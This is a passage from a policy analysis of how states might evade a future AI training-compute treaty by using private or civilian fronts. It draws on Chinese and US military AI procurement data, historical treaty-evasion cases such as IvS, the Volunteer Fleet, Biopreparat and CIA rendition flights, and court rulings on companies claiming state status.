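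The most detailed count for China is in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The three researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for candidates by keyword, then classified each notice twice, using further keywords and a language model. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly, so the set includes drones, simulators and data labelling as well as models.

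1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts under its parent company if the subsidiary named one. Of these, 243, or 72 percent, reported no state ownership. The study calls them nontraditional vendors.

| Supplier type | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total stated value | Average contract |
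| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Vendors won the most contracts of the three groups (764) but only 26 percent of the money, while state-owned enterprises won about 63 percent. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Just over a quarter of the notices didn't include a contract value, so the percentages are approximate.

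The 72 percent figure depends on what companies disclosed about themselves. McFaul and colleagues relied mainly on company websites and business registrations, and they expect many of the vendors to have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. They had no access to classified contracts and do not claim that the public ones are representative.

A company's legal owner can change while the people behind it largely stay the same. iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other vendor, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021. Reports then indicated that iFlytek had sold its stake, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. However, iFlytek is not a state laboratory, and the study doesn't give a reason for the sale.

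Sichuan Tengden is closer to the state-to-private route. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested heavily in it. It sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. McFaul and colleagues classify it as a nontraditional vendor, and it would probably count as private under a treaty that relied on what companies report about their owners. But ordinary industrial policy also often leads state engineers to leave and start businesses with public investment.

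Companies have commercial reasons to seek this work without being told to. In total, 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts. Winning a public tender can lead to invitation-only contracts, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also describes tax incentives and subsidies that encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for military use. In the CSET study, 73 of the vendors were founded from 2015 to 2017, when Beijing was promoting military-civil fusion, but the researchers say their data offers little insight into why.

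These figures show that private suppliers are already common in Chinese military AI, even with no treaty to evade. An inspector who found a military project at a private company would therefore learn very little about whether the state had put it there to evade a treaty. The evidence does not show that the PLA has had frontier models trained outside its own laboratories. A typical vendor contract, at $170,048, is far too small to pay for training one.

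The US Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, including many in China's defence sector, but the great majority of the vendors and research institutions in the CSET data face no US sanctions. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) used procurement records to identify at least 23 Chinese partners of Nvidia, the AI chip designer, that had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations listed for their military ties. The awards do not prove that anyone delivered the goods, and the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Official data also conceals the names of some buyers.

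The United States relies on private suppliers too. Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in AI contracts from the Department of Defense to nearly 323 companies in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, almost the same period as the CSET study. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 new federal AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, including 1,319 from the Department of Defense. Of the firms, 87 percent held only one or two contracts. Agencies most often awarded contracts through open competition, but they awarded a significant number without it. Denford and colleagues think this was likely because officials believed only one firm could do the work, so a no-bid contract does not prove that the state directs the firm.

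The American and Chinese counts cannot be compared. Denford and colleagues included any contract whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and they did not sort suppliers by owner. Sorting them would have made little difference, since most American arms makers are private companies. "Nontraditional" also has a different meaning in the United States, where it refers to firms outside the established defence industry. By that definition, nontraditional companies received over $122 billion from the Pentagon in the last fiscal year for goods and services of all kinds, compared with $372 billion for the large traditional contractors, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures in Mint's *The Pentagon is finally buying (some) weapons from startups*.

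Other countries also mix public and private developers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 examples of military AI systems from nine countries. The named developers of 20 are companies, though some, such as the Chinese aircraft maker AVIC, are state-owned. Armed forces or defence agencies developed five, and an American agency and a company are both named for the last. Treating private supply to the military as a sign of evasion would put most of the US defence industry under suspicion, but accepting every private supplier at face value would mean accepting Sichuan Tengden too.

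### What the state gives up

Unlike a ministry's own laboratory, a private developer can restrict how its government uses its models. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the frontier developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on the Pentagon's classified networks. Eight months later it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*), and media reports described the military as struggling to remove the models from critical systems. The Pentagon has since made deals with other developers that appear to give it more control.

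The ministry could write a stricter contract that gives it a veto over research plans and the right to approve senior staff. But each clause would help another government prove that the state directs the project.

This trade-off fits into the earlier condition for when relabelling pays, V > C + pF. Let s be the share of the exemption's value V that the state still receives when a company does the work. The route then pays when

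sV > C + pF

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 10, the cost of the move C is 2, and the penalty F is 20. Under a loose contract, the state keeps half the value (s = 0.5), and the chance p of a successful challenge is 0.1. The state keeps 5, while the cost plus the expected penalty is 2 + (0.1 × 20) = 4, so it gains from the move. Under a tight contract, the state keeps nine tenths of the value (s = 0.9), but p rises to 0.4. It then keeps 9, which is less than 2 + (0.4 × 20) = 10, so it would do better to leave the work where it was.

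Moving the work into a company also creates a risk of leaks. The company may have foreign investors and staff who never expected to work on a military secret, and any of them might reveal who ordered the project. A ministry would have to trust the company to protect the model weights from theft as well. Scher and Thiergart include securing weights among the measures that need an early start.

The company will also have its own plans for the technology. Chengdu JOUAV Automation, a drone maker that won 12 contracts in the CSET data, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and says it has sold to clients in 40 countries. A ministry that placed sensitive work with such a company would have to either allow foreign sales or forbid them. Forbidding them would cost the company money and remove some of the best evidence that it was an ordinary business.

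AI work is hardest to move into a private company when it is a secret, specialised project that a state laboratory already does well. The state would have to move the team, and foreign intelligence services might notice when a laboratory closed and its staff reappeared at a new company. The move is easiest for general-purpose models, which companies build anyway because civilian customers pay for them.

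A state may not need to move any work if private developers are already ahead in general-purpose models. Instead of building its own frontier laboratory, a ministry can wait for a company to train a model above the state limit and then buy a licence. The state would get the model without relabelling any developer or giving an order that another government could discover.

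## Have states used private or civilian fronts to get around earlier treaties?

States have used companies and civilian agencies to get around treaties on submarines, naval passage, biological weapons and air travel. In some cases the treaty's rule did not apply to bodies labeled private or civilian, so the label gave the state an exemption. In others the rule still applied, and the label only hid the violation from other governments.

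A private or civilian label can exempt a state's conduct from a treaty or only hide a breach. The label gave an exemption if the state could still defend its conduct under the treaty's text once every other party knew all the facts. If the state would then have to stop or admit a breach, the label only hid the conduct. Anyone drafting an AI treaty needs to know which problem they face, because better wording can remove an exemption but can't reveal hidden conduct.

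### German submarines and a Dutch company

After the First World War, Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Mazal Library reproduces, prohibited the "construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes", in Germany. Commercial submarines were already feasible, since a German cargo submarine, the *Deutschland*, had carried goods to the United States in 1916. The ban covered shipping lines as well as the navy, so private ownership or civilian use did not exempt a submarine.

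The rules on aircraft were looser, because the treaty banned only military and naval aviation. Milde (2008), in *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law*, recounts that the Allies tried to confiscate equipment that they called military and Germany called civil. The "Nine Rules", which came into force in May 1922, sorted aircraft by technical features. A single-seater with more than 60 horsepower counted as military, and so did an aircraft that could fly faster than 170 kilometres per hour. Germany soon protested that much of the Allies' own civil equipment in German skies met the military definition. Milde, a former director of the legal bureau of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, concludes that technical features alone will never settle whether an aircraft is civil or military.

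The submarine ban left no such boundary to argue over, so German shipbuilders went abroad. In July 1922 they set up a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), with capital from three German yards and a head office in The Hague, according to *The Inter-War Years*, a history on uboat.net. Hans Techel, who had led Krupp's submarine design team since 1907, ran the engineering staff. The German navy secretly supported the company and put ministry funds into it in 1925. Karl Bartenbach, a former German naval officer, was one of its main administrators, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

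IvS sold designs to Turkey, Finland, the Soviet Union, Spain and Sweden. Foreign yards built the boats and foreign navies operated them, but the sales gave the German navy working prototypes. A yard in Cádiz built one of the prototypes in 1929 and 1930, and a Finnish yard launched another in 1933. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, traces three later classes of U-boat to IvS designs, including the Type VII, the main German ocean-going submarine of the Second World War.

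This work may not have breached Article 191. Weapons and Warfare describes the article as a ban on submarine "design and construction", but the text mentions only construction and acquisition. At least in its English wording, it also forbids them only "in Germany", whereas the preceding clause applies to the German state wherever it acts: "Germany is forbidden to construct or acquire" warships beyond a fixed number of replacements. A Dutch company that drew plans for a Turkish submarine was not building a submarine in Germany or acquiring one for it. The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and was not a party to the treaty.

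So IvS had something close to an exemption, but it came from the company's location and the gap around design work. Private ownership added nothing to it, since the article bound private Germans too. Using a company did hide the navy's role. This was useful because, even though the navy could have made a respectable legal argument in the open, the Allies had troops in the Rhineland until 1930 and could respond without winning a lawsuit.

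In 1927 a Berlin newspaper exposed part of the navy's secret spending when it reported that Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the hidden funds, had invested in a failing film company. The defence minister resigned, but IvS carried on. Fuller evidence emerged only after Germany's defeat in 1945. The Nuremberg trial records include Scherff's outline, in *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy*, of a planned history covering the evasion of Versailles and secret rearmament. The design work had been put to use long before then. Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned its first new one the same month.

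If an AI treaty covered only training on a party's territory, a government could use the same workaround by paying a foreign company to train a model in a country outside the treaty. That government would be better placed than the German navy was, because the company could send it the finished weights. IvS could send plans and experience back to Germany, but Germany still had to build the boats, and other governments could see a shipyard at work.

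### The Russian Volunteer Fleet in the Turkish Straits

The Volunteer Fleet is the closest of the four cases to true relabelling, because its ships changed legal status in the middle of a voyage. They had to get past an old rule barring foreign warships from the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus. European powers agreed in 1841 that such ships "have always been forbidden" to enter, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Straits Convention*. The Treaty of Paris of 1856, reprinted by Salem Press, kept the rule, but a treaty of 1871 relaxed it slightly. Lord Granville told the House of Lords that the Ottoman government could now open the Straits in peacetime to the warships of friendly powers if it thought this necessary, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

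When Russia went to war with Japan in February 1904, its Black Sea warships could not leave through the Straits, but its merchant ships could pass freely.

Russia also had ships that were part merchant ship and part warship. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, explains that a patriotic association raised money for fast ships in 1877–78, when war with Britain seemed likely and the Russian navy was small. These ships became the Volunteer Fleet, which the government subsidised. In peacetime they flew the merchant flag and mostly carried ordinary cargo, though the state also hired many of them as transports. On each ship, the captain and at least one other officer held naval commissions, and the crew trained for naval duties.

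On 4 and 6 July 1904, two of these ships, the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*, passed through the Straits under the merchant flag. They kept that flag through the Suez Canal, and the *Peterburg* took on a Red Sea pilot as a commercial vessel. Once in the Red Sea, they hoisted the flag of the Imperial Navy. On 13 July the *Peterburg* seized the *Malacca*, a British mail steamer with about 4,000 tons of cargo, and a Russian crew took her away as a prize.

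Other governments had reason to expect that the fleet would use a commercial flag. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, cites a Japanese official as saying that Japan had expected ships to leave the Black Sea that way. Japan had asked Britain, France and Germany to press Turkey to prevent it, and they had promised to do so if necessary. The Ottoman authorities could also be strict when they chose. Less than a month earlier, they had made a British yacht land two toy saluting cannon before it passed the Dardanelles, according to a correspondent quoted in the Manawatu Herald's *The War* (1904).

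Britain objected that if the *Peterburg* was a warship in early July, she had no right to pass the Straits. If she was a merchant ship, the Foreign Secretary told the Lords, it was "intolerable" that she should turn into a warship within a short time and harry neutral trade (Hansard (1904)). The prime minister, Arthur Balfour, made the same argument in the Commons that day, saying that such ships "either had no right to issue or no right to take that action" (Hansard (1904)).

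The argument is persuasive, but no written rule supported its second half. The Straits treaties prohibited warships from passing through but did not cover merchant ships that became warships afterwards. Hansard's *Russian Seizures of British Ships* records that Balfour later conceded the case was "entirely a new" one.

Russia made concessions over the ships but kept its legal position. It agreed to release the *Malacca* after a purely formal examination at a neutral port, and the ship was freed at Algiers on 27 July. It also released two other steamers, promised to treat any further captures by the fleet as if they had never happened, and agreed to withdraw the fleet's ships from the Red Sea. But Balfour told the Commons that the two governments had not agreed on the general principle. In early August Russia still defended the seizure in an official statement, and London newspapers suspected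 that it had released the *Malacca* only because the munitions on board belonged to the British government (Papers Past). The fleet's ships were slow to leave. In September the Auckland Star's *The Volunteer Cruisers* (1904) reported them off Zanzibar, where the crew of the *Smolensk* hoped to take on coal.

This label therefore gave a contested exemption. Flying the merchant flag involved some pretence, especially towards the Suez pilots, but Russia kept defending the seizure after everybody knew the facts. The risk of a quarrel with Britain forced it to back down.

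### What the Hague rules fixed and left open

The incident put the conversion of merchant ships on the agenda of the 1907 Hague Peace Conference. The resulting treaty, *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), set conditions that a converted ship must meet to count as a warship. The ship must be under the direct authority, immediate control and responsibility of the state whose flag it flies. It must carry the external marks of a warship, its commander must hold a state commission and appear on the navy's list of officers, and its crew must be under military discipline. It must obey the laws of war, and the state must announce the conversion as soon as possible.

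These conditions also addressed an older worry about private ships claiming a state's privileges. European states had abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, in the Declaration of Paris of 1856. When Prussia invited private shipowners to join a volunteer navy in 1870, the question arose whether this was privateering under a new name, according to the introductory note in lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships* (1907). Under the 1907 rules, a private ship had to accept naval command to claim a warship's rights.

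But the *Peterburg*, with her commissioned captain and trained crew, could easily have met most of these conditions. The trouble in 1904 was when and where she changed status, and the conference failed to agree on rules for that. Britain wanted states to convert ships only in their own ports. It argued that warships may stop and search neutral vessels, so neutrals are entitled to know which ships are warships. Germany, Russia and France replied that no existing rule prevented a state from converting its own ships on the high seas, where no other state has jurisdiction.

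Italy proposed a compromise under which a ship that left its country's waters after war had broken out could not change character on the high seas or in another state's waters. This rule would have covered the *Peterburg*, which left five months into the war. Nine states voted for the proposal and seven against, a result Higgins calls indecisive. According to the convention's preamble, the place of conversion "remains outside the scope of this agreement".

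The delegates also failed to agree on when a converted warship could become a merchant ship again. Austria-Hungary wanted conversion to last until the end of the war. The Japanese delegate noted that without such a rule, a ship could drop its naval status at sea as easily as it had acquired it, and then enter a neutral port free of the restrictions on warships. A conference in London in 1908–09 reopened both questions but settled neither. A New Zealand parliamentary paper from the period, held by the National Library of New Zealand, acknowledges that no generally recognised rule of international law forbade conversion at sea.

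An AI treaty would have the same gap if a ministry could nationalise a company as soon as its training run ended. One remedy, following the Italian proposal, is to fix a developer's status for a period once it has begun covered work. This would be harder to enforce on a laboratory than on a ship, because a ministry can take control of a company without any public act. The *Peterburg* had to reveal its conversion by raising a naval flag before it could lawfully stop other ships.

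### Biopreparat and a ban that already covered civilians

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, has no exemption for civilian or private bodies. Each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under a version of the jurisdiction-or-control formula, each party must also prevent anyone else from doing so on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control.

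The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It placed much of the new work in Biopreparat, which it set up in the early 1970s under the civilian agency for the microbiological industry. Biopreparat was a state body, so it was a civilian front rather than a private one. The defence ministry paid for the weapons work and set its requirements. Biopreparat ran research institutes at Obolensk, for bacteria, and Koltsovo, for viruses, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce anthrax in bulk. It also made vaccines and medicines, which gave its scientists a legitimate reason to have fermenters and grow dangerous microbes.

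The civilian label helped the Soviet Union only by concealing the purpose of the work. If other governments had known everything, the Soviet Union would have had no defence under the text of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention permits work with a peaceful justification, and a pharmaceutical organisation can offer one more plausibly than an army laboratory can. The same cover would work even better for military AI, which differs so little from civilian AI.

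However, the secrecy did not depend on the civilian label. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for more than a decade, though the laboratory was known to belong to the defence ministry. The convention did not provide for inspections. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

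Insiders exposed Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. The British and American governments pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts obstructed them and denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who had helped manage the deception, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year.

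In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, starting with non-military ones. Visits to former Biopreparat institutes followed, but Russia never let Britain or the United States into its military biological laboratories, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s. The civilian label that had helped hide the institutes ended up making them easier to inspect than the openly military laboratories.

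Biopreparat is strong evidence that an owner-neutral rule does not prevent cheating, but it does not show that such a rule is worthless. If the convention had bound only armed forces, the programme Pasechnik revealed would have been embarrassing but arguably legal, and Moscow could have replied that the treaty did not cover civilian institutes. Under the actual text, once the evidence was good enough, Moscow could only deny the programme or admit it.

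### Rendition flights on private aircraft

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) moved terrorism suspects between countries without extradition or any other legal procedure, often to places where they risked torture. This is known as extraordinary rendition. The CIA used business jets and an executive version of the Boeing 737, with American civil registrations and no airline logo. Some appeared to belong to Premier Executive Transport Services, a private company in Massachusetts, and the press believed such companies were fronts. Operators changed one aircraft's registration number several times.

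A civil appearance was useful because the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, covers only civil aircraft. A civil aircraft on a non-scheduled flight may cross another party's territory, or land there to refuel, without prior permission, though the authorities may search it on the ground. A state aircraft needs special authorisation even to fly over. Under Article 3(b), aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" count as state aircraft.

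The word "used" makes this a test of function. Milde argues that design, registration and ownership are only clues, and that an aircraft's status depends on what it is doing at the time. An unarmed fighter that delivers medicine could be a civil aircraft, and a chartered airliner could be a state aircraft. The US government took the same view in 1985, when its fighters forced down an Egyptian airliner that was carrying suspected terrorists under a government charter. It argued that the airliner was operating as a state aircraft because it was serving an exclusively state purpose, had armed military personnel on board and was flying a secret mission.

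Milde concludes that the rendition flights were state flights by that standard, because they used civil-looking aircraft for clandestine police and security work. On his analysis, they broke the convention whenever they entered foreign airspace without special authorisation, and their private label did not exempt them from that requirement.

The CIA could have argued that its aircraft fell within the convention, as civil aircraft do, because Article 3(b) lists military, customs and police services but not intelligence. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the International Legal Obligations of Council of Europe Member States* (2006) cites a 1993 ICAO study that reported this as the predominant view of aircraft on other kinds of state service. To claim an exemption on this basis, the CIA would have had to argue that transporting prisoners was not police work, and its aircraft would have been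 open to search.

In the view of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, a state that hides a flight's public purpose to avoid asking for permission cannot later claim state status for the aircraft. The host state can then treat the aircraft as civil and search it.

| How the flight presents itself | Advance permission | Search on the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
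| As civil, truthfully | Not required for a non-scheduled flight | Allowed |
| As a state flight, with permission but without disclosing its mission | Required and obtained | Only with the captain's consent |
| As civil, while on undeclared state business | Required but not sought | Allowed, because the state cannot claim immunity |

This deals well with a false label, because it denies the state the advantages of both categories. The Commission added that a European government with serious reasons to suspect such a flight must make the plane land and then search it. The Commission also thought that an undeclared state flight would breach Article 4, under which parties agree not to misuse civil aviation. Milde, who had studied the article's history for ICAO, disagreed and called its application to rendition "very far-fetched".

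None of this helps a government that does not know what is on board. In March 2006 the Council of Europe's secretary general, Terry Davis, published a survey of member states. According to *Raad van Europa komt met rapport over CIA-vluchten* (2006), none appeared to have a procedure for checking whether civil aircraft were being used for purposes incompatible with human rights. A Council of Europe inquiry also found that some member states had cooperated with the CIA or deliberately ignored what it was doing.

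The private aircraft still left records. The inquiry, part of which appears in *CIA detention centers Europe*, combined witness accounts with data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It traced flights between known detention centres and suspected sites in Poland and Romania. President George W. Bush acknowledged the secret detention programme in September 2006. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Poland, Romania and other states for their part in the programme, under human rights law rather than the Chicago Convention. Milde had thought ICAO was unlikely to act, because a group of states would have had to propose action.

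A treaty that classified AI developers by function would have the same weakness as Article 3(b), because the test depends on information that the suspected state holds. The Venice Commission's remedy would also be harder to use. Rendition flights had to land at foreign airports, where officials could in principle board them, but a company that trains a model for its own government may never put anything within a foreign inspector's reach.

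### Why known cases are a biased sample

These four cases cannot show how often such evasion succeeds, because fronts that were never exposed are missing from the historical record. States may have tried it four times and been exposed each time, or tried it forty times and been exposed in only four. Historians also focus on dramatic cases, which leaves out states that considered a front and decided against it.

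The bias is stronger for evasion by concealment than for evasion by exemption. Outsiders learned of Biopreparat because two senior insiders left, and of the full extent of Germany's naval evasion because Germany lost a war. Without those events, both might still be rumours. Evasion by exemption happens in the open, as with the Volunteer Fleet, so it should be easier to count if someone recognises it. But it is hard to recognise, because a company that meets every condition of a lighter rule looks like any other company the rule covers.

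The fronts that depended on secrecy were also exposed late. Biopreparat operated for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, and IvS had delivered its prototypes well before the Nuremberg trials. Only the Volunteer Fleet drew an effective response within weeks, because the injured party was a major naval power and the *Malacca* was still at sea. A frontier training run lasts months, so if the parties to an AI treaty learned of a front as slowly as Britain learned of Biopreparat, they would find out only after it had trained several generations of models.

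## How could a company use state backing to claim an exemption?

Suppose a treaty caps training compute for every developer except the parties' armed forces and "their contractors". A company that wants to train above the cap would need a link to the government that qualifies it as a contractor. Because the exemption depends on this link, the company would advertise it, whereas the German navy hid its link to IvS.

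The company would normally look for the weakest tie that the treaty's wording accepts, since stronger ties cost it more money or independence.

### Five ties, from a contract to full ownership

A supply contract is the weakest tie to the state. It leaves the company's owners and managers in place and may involve only a tiny part of its business. It also brings in money, so the company might want it even without an exemption.

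A government can also designate a company's work as a national project. The designation might bring priority access to electricity and chips, or it might be little more than an announcement. The government doesn't have to buy any shares, and it may not need the company's consent. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, the US president can make a company put defence orders ahead of its other orders.

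An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, but its influence depends more on the terms than on the size of the stake. The US government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, yet Intel announced in 2025 that the government would have no seat on its board and would usually vote with the board. At US Steel, a "golden share" lets the government veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

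A company could tie itself more closely to the state by running a state facility. The US government owns Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, and a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs it. An AI company could train a model in a government data centre under a similar management contract. The state would control the building, the machines and who may enter. But the tie would cover only that facility, so the company's own data centres would stay under the cap unless the treaty exempted everything the operator did.

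Full state ownership turns the company into a state laboratory. If the treaty exempts state laboratories, other governments can't call the label false, even if the same engineers continue the same training run. The old shareholders get only whatever the government paid them, so this version of the route needs a government that wants the model badly.

The sample wording below is invented.

| Tie | Exemption it would satisfy | What the company gives up |
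| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | "Contractors of a party's armed forces" | Some control over how the customer uses the model |
| Designation | "Projects of national importance" | Possibly the choice of whom to serve first |
| Equity stake | "Developers in which a party holds shares" | Part of its profits, and perhaps a veto |
| Operation of a state facility | "Work at facilities that a party owns" | Control of the site and the machines |
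| Full state ownership | "Developers that a party wholly owns" | Its independence |

### One contract each could exempt the whole frontier

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Those four companies build most of the leading American models, and Meta was the most obvious developer without an agreement. If a treaty had exempted defence contractors from its cap, all four companies would have been exempt, and the cap would have applied to almost no developer at the American frontier.

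The contracts are also small relative to the revenue of the companies that hold them. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over that period, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year. Fortune (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026, so the contract would have supplied about 0.2 percent of it.

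Drafters could narrow the clause so that it exempts only work done under a defence contract, not everything a contractor does. A company that planned five training runs above the cap, only one of them for the ministry, would then get an exemption for that run instead of all five. But one exempt run may be enough, because the company could train a large general model under the contract, adapt one copy for the armed forces and sell another to the public. To prevent this, the treaty would have to restrict what the company did with the model afterwards.

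A developer may not need its own contract with the ministry to claim an exemption. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025, and defence contractors have built Claude into products they sell to the government. An exemption for "contractors and subcontractors" would therefore cover developers that had never dealt directly with the military.

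No source shows that any company sought a Pentagon agreement or a government shareholding to escape a treaty, and no such treaty existed. The four developers had ordinary commercial reasons to sign their Pentagon agreements. But those existing agreements could qualify them for a badly worded exemption on the day it came into force. In the earlier condition for when relabelling is worthwhile, V > C + pF, their cost of changing status (C) would therefore be close to zero.

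### The US government as a shareholder

Federal ownership of AI developers is still only a proposal. In June 2026, US officials were weighing a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year, and that the fund might pay a dividend to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each leading AI company. Industry supporters had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and some industry leaders hoped sharing the wealth would make AI more popular.

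By July, the proposed government stake in OpenAI was 5 percent. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks and rising political pressure on the company. Altman also suggested that every leading AI company give the same share, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

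President Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, had warned other technology executives in June that people who wanted to nationalise the laboratories had momentum.

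Such a stake would fit a wider policy. The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that CBS News reported. The count may overstate what the government owns, because when it stood at 40, Cato said it included both announced and completed deals. The best-known holdings are in chips, steel and minerals. Trump said in November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia too, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

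Donating a stake would be an expensive way to get an exemption. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. At that valuation, donating 5 percent would cost the other shareholders $150 billion, whereas a defence contract would bring the company money. No sensible company would donate shares just for the exemption if a contract would also secure it. But a company that had already donated shares for other reasons would get the exemption at no extra cost.

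The stake would also make the government less willing to refuse a false military label, because it would lose money on its $150 billion of shares by refusing. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute made the general point to CBS News, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

State ownership could also make a government stricter. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that federal stakes in the AI supply chain could give leverage to a future president who wanted to "seriously regulate this industry". A company that gave the state a stake to escape a treaty might face stricter regulation at home.

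### How courts have treated borrowed state status

Companies have argued in court that a government's legal protection also covers them, and the outcome has depended heavily on how lawmakers or judges defined that protection. These cases reached court because someone outside the government could sue. An AI treaty may not give anyone that right, so the cases are more useful for their reasoning than for predicting what would happen under a treaty.

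WhatsApp sued the Israeli company NSO Group in 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send spyware to about 1,400 phones. NSO replied that it had acted for foreign governments and therefore shared their immunity from lawsuits. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected this claim. NSO did not fit the definition of a foreign state in a 1976 US statute, which includes state organs and companies majority-owned by the state. The court held that the statute ruled out a separate immunity for private companies, whatever their government customers did with the product.

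Selling spyware to more governments would not have brought NSO closer to meeting that definition. Likewise, government contracts would not qualify a defence contractor for exemption under an AI treaty that exempted only a closed list of state bodies. The result might have been different if Israel had owned 51 percent of NSO, although the statute also denies immunity for much commercial activity. NSO's claim was also weak because no government came forward to support it, as the US government pointed out when it advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case. An AI company that claimed a treaty exemption would probably have its own government's support.

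The drug company Allergan went further and paid a tribe to take ownership of some of its patents. Competitors had asked the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel the patents on Restasis, Allergan's treatment for dry eyes. In September 2017, with the challenge well under way, Allergan transferred them to the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe, which has the immunity from lawsuits that US law gives to recognised tribes. Allergan paid the tribe $13.75 million and promised up to $15 million a year in royalties, and the tribe licensed the patents back to it. Allergan went on selling the same drug, so the transfer was almost purely a relabelling.

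The tribe then asked the board to drop the case. The board applied a look-through test and refused, partly because Allergan had kept so many rights that it was still the effective owner. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe v. Mylan* (2018), but for a different reason. It held that tribal immunity does not apply to this kind of review, which resembles a federal agency reconsidering its own decision more than a private lawsuit. The court did not decide whether the transfer was a sham.

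Allergan lost, but the Federal Circuit did not rule that companies are barred from renting a sovereign's status. If an AI company transferred a training project to a ministry and kept exclusive commercial rights to the model, the board's reasoning would count against its claim to an exemption. The Federal Circuit's reasoning would help defeat that claim only if the treaty's exemption did not apply to the proceeding in question.

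Contractors can succeed when the government really did make the decision that they are defending. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

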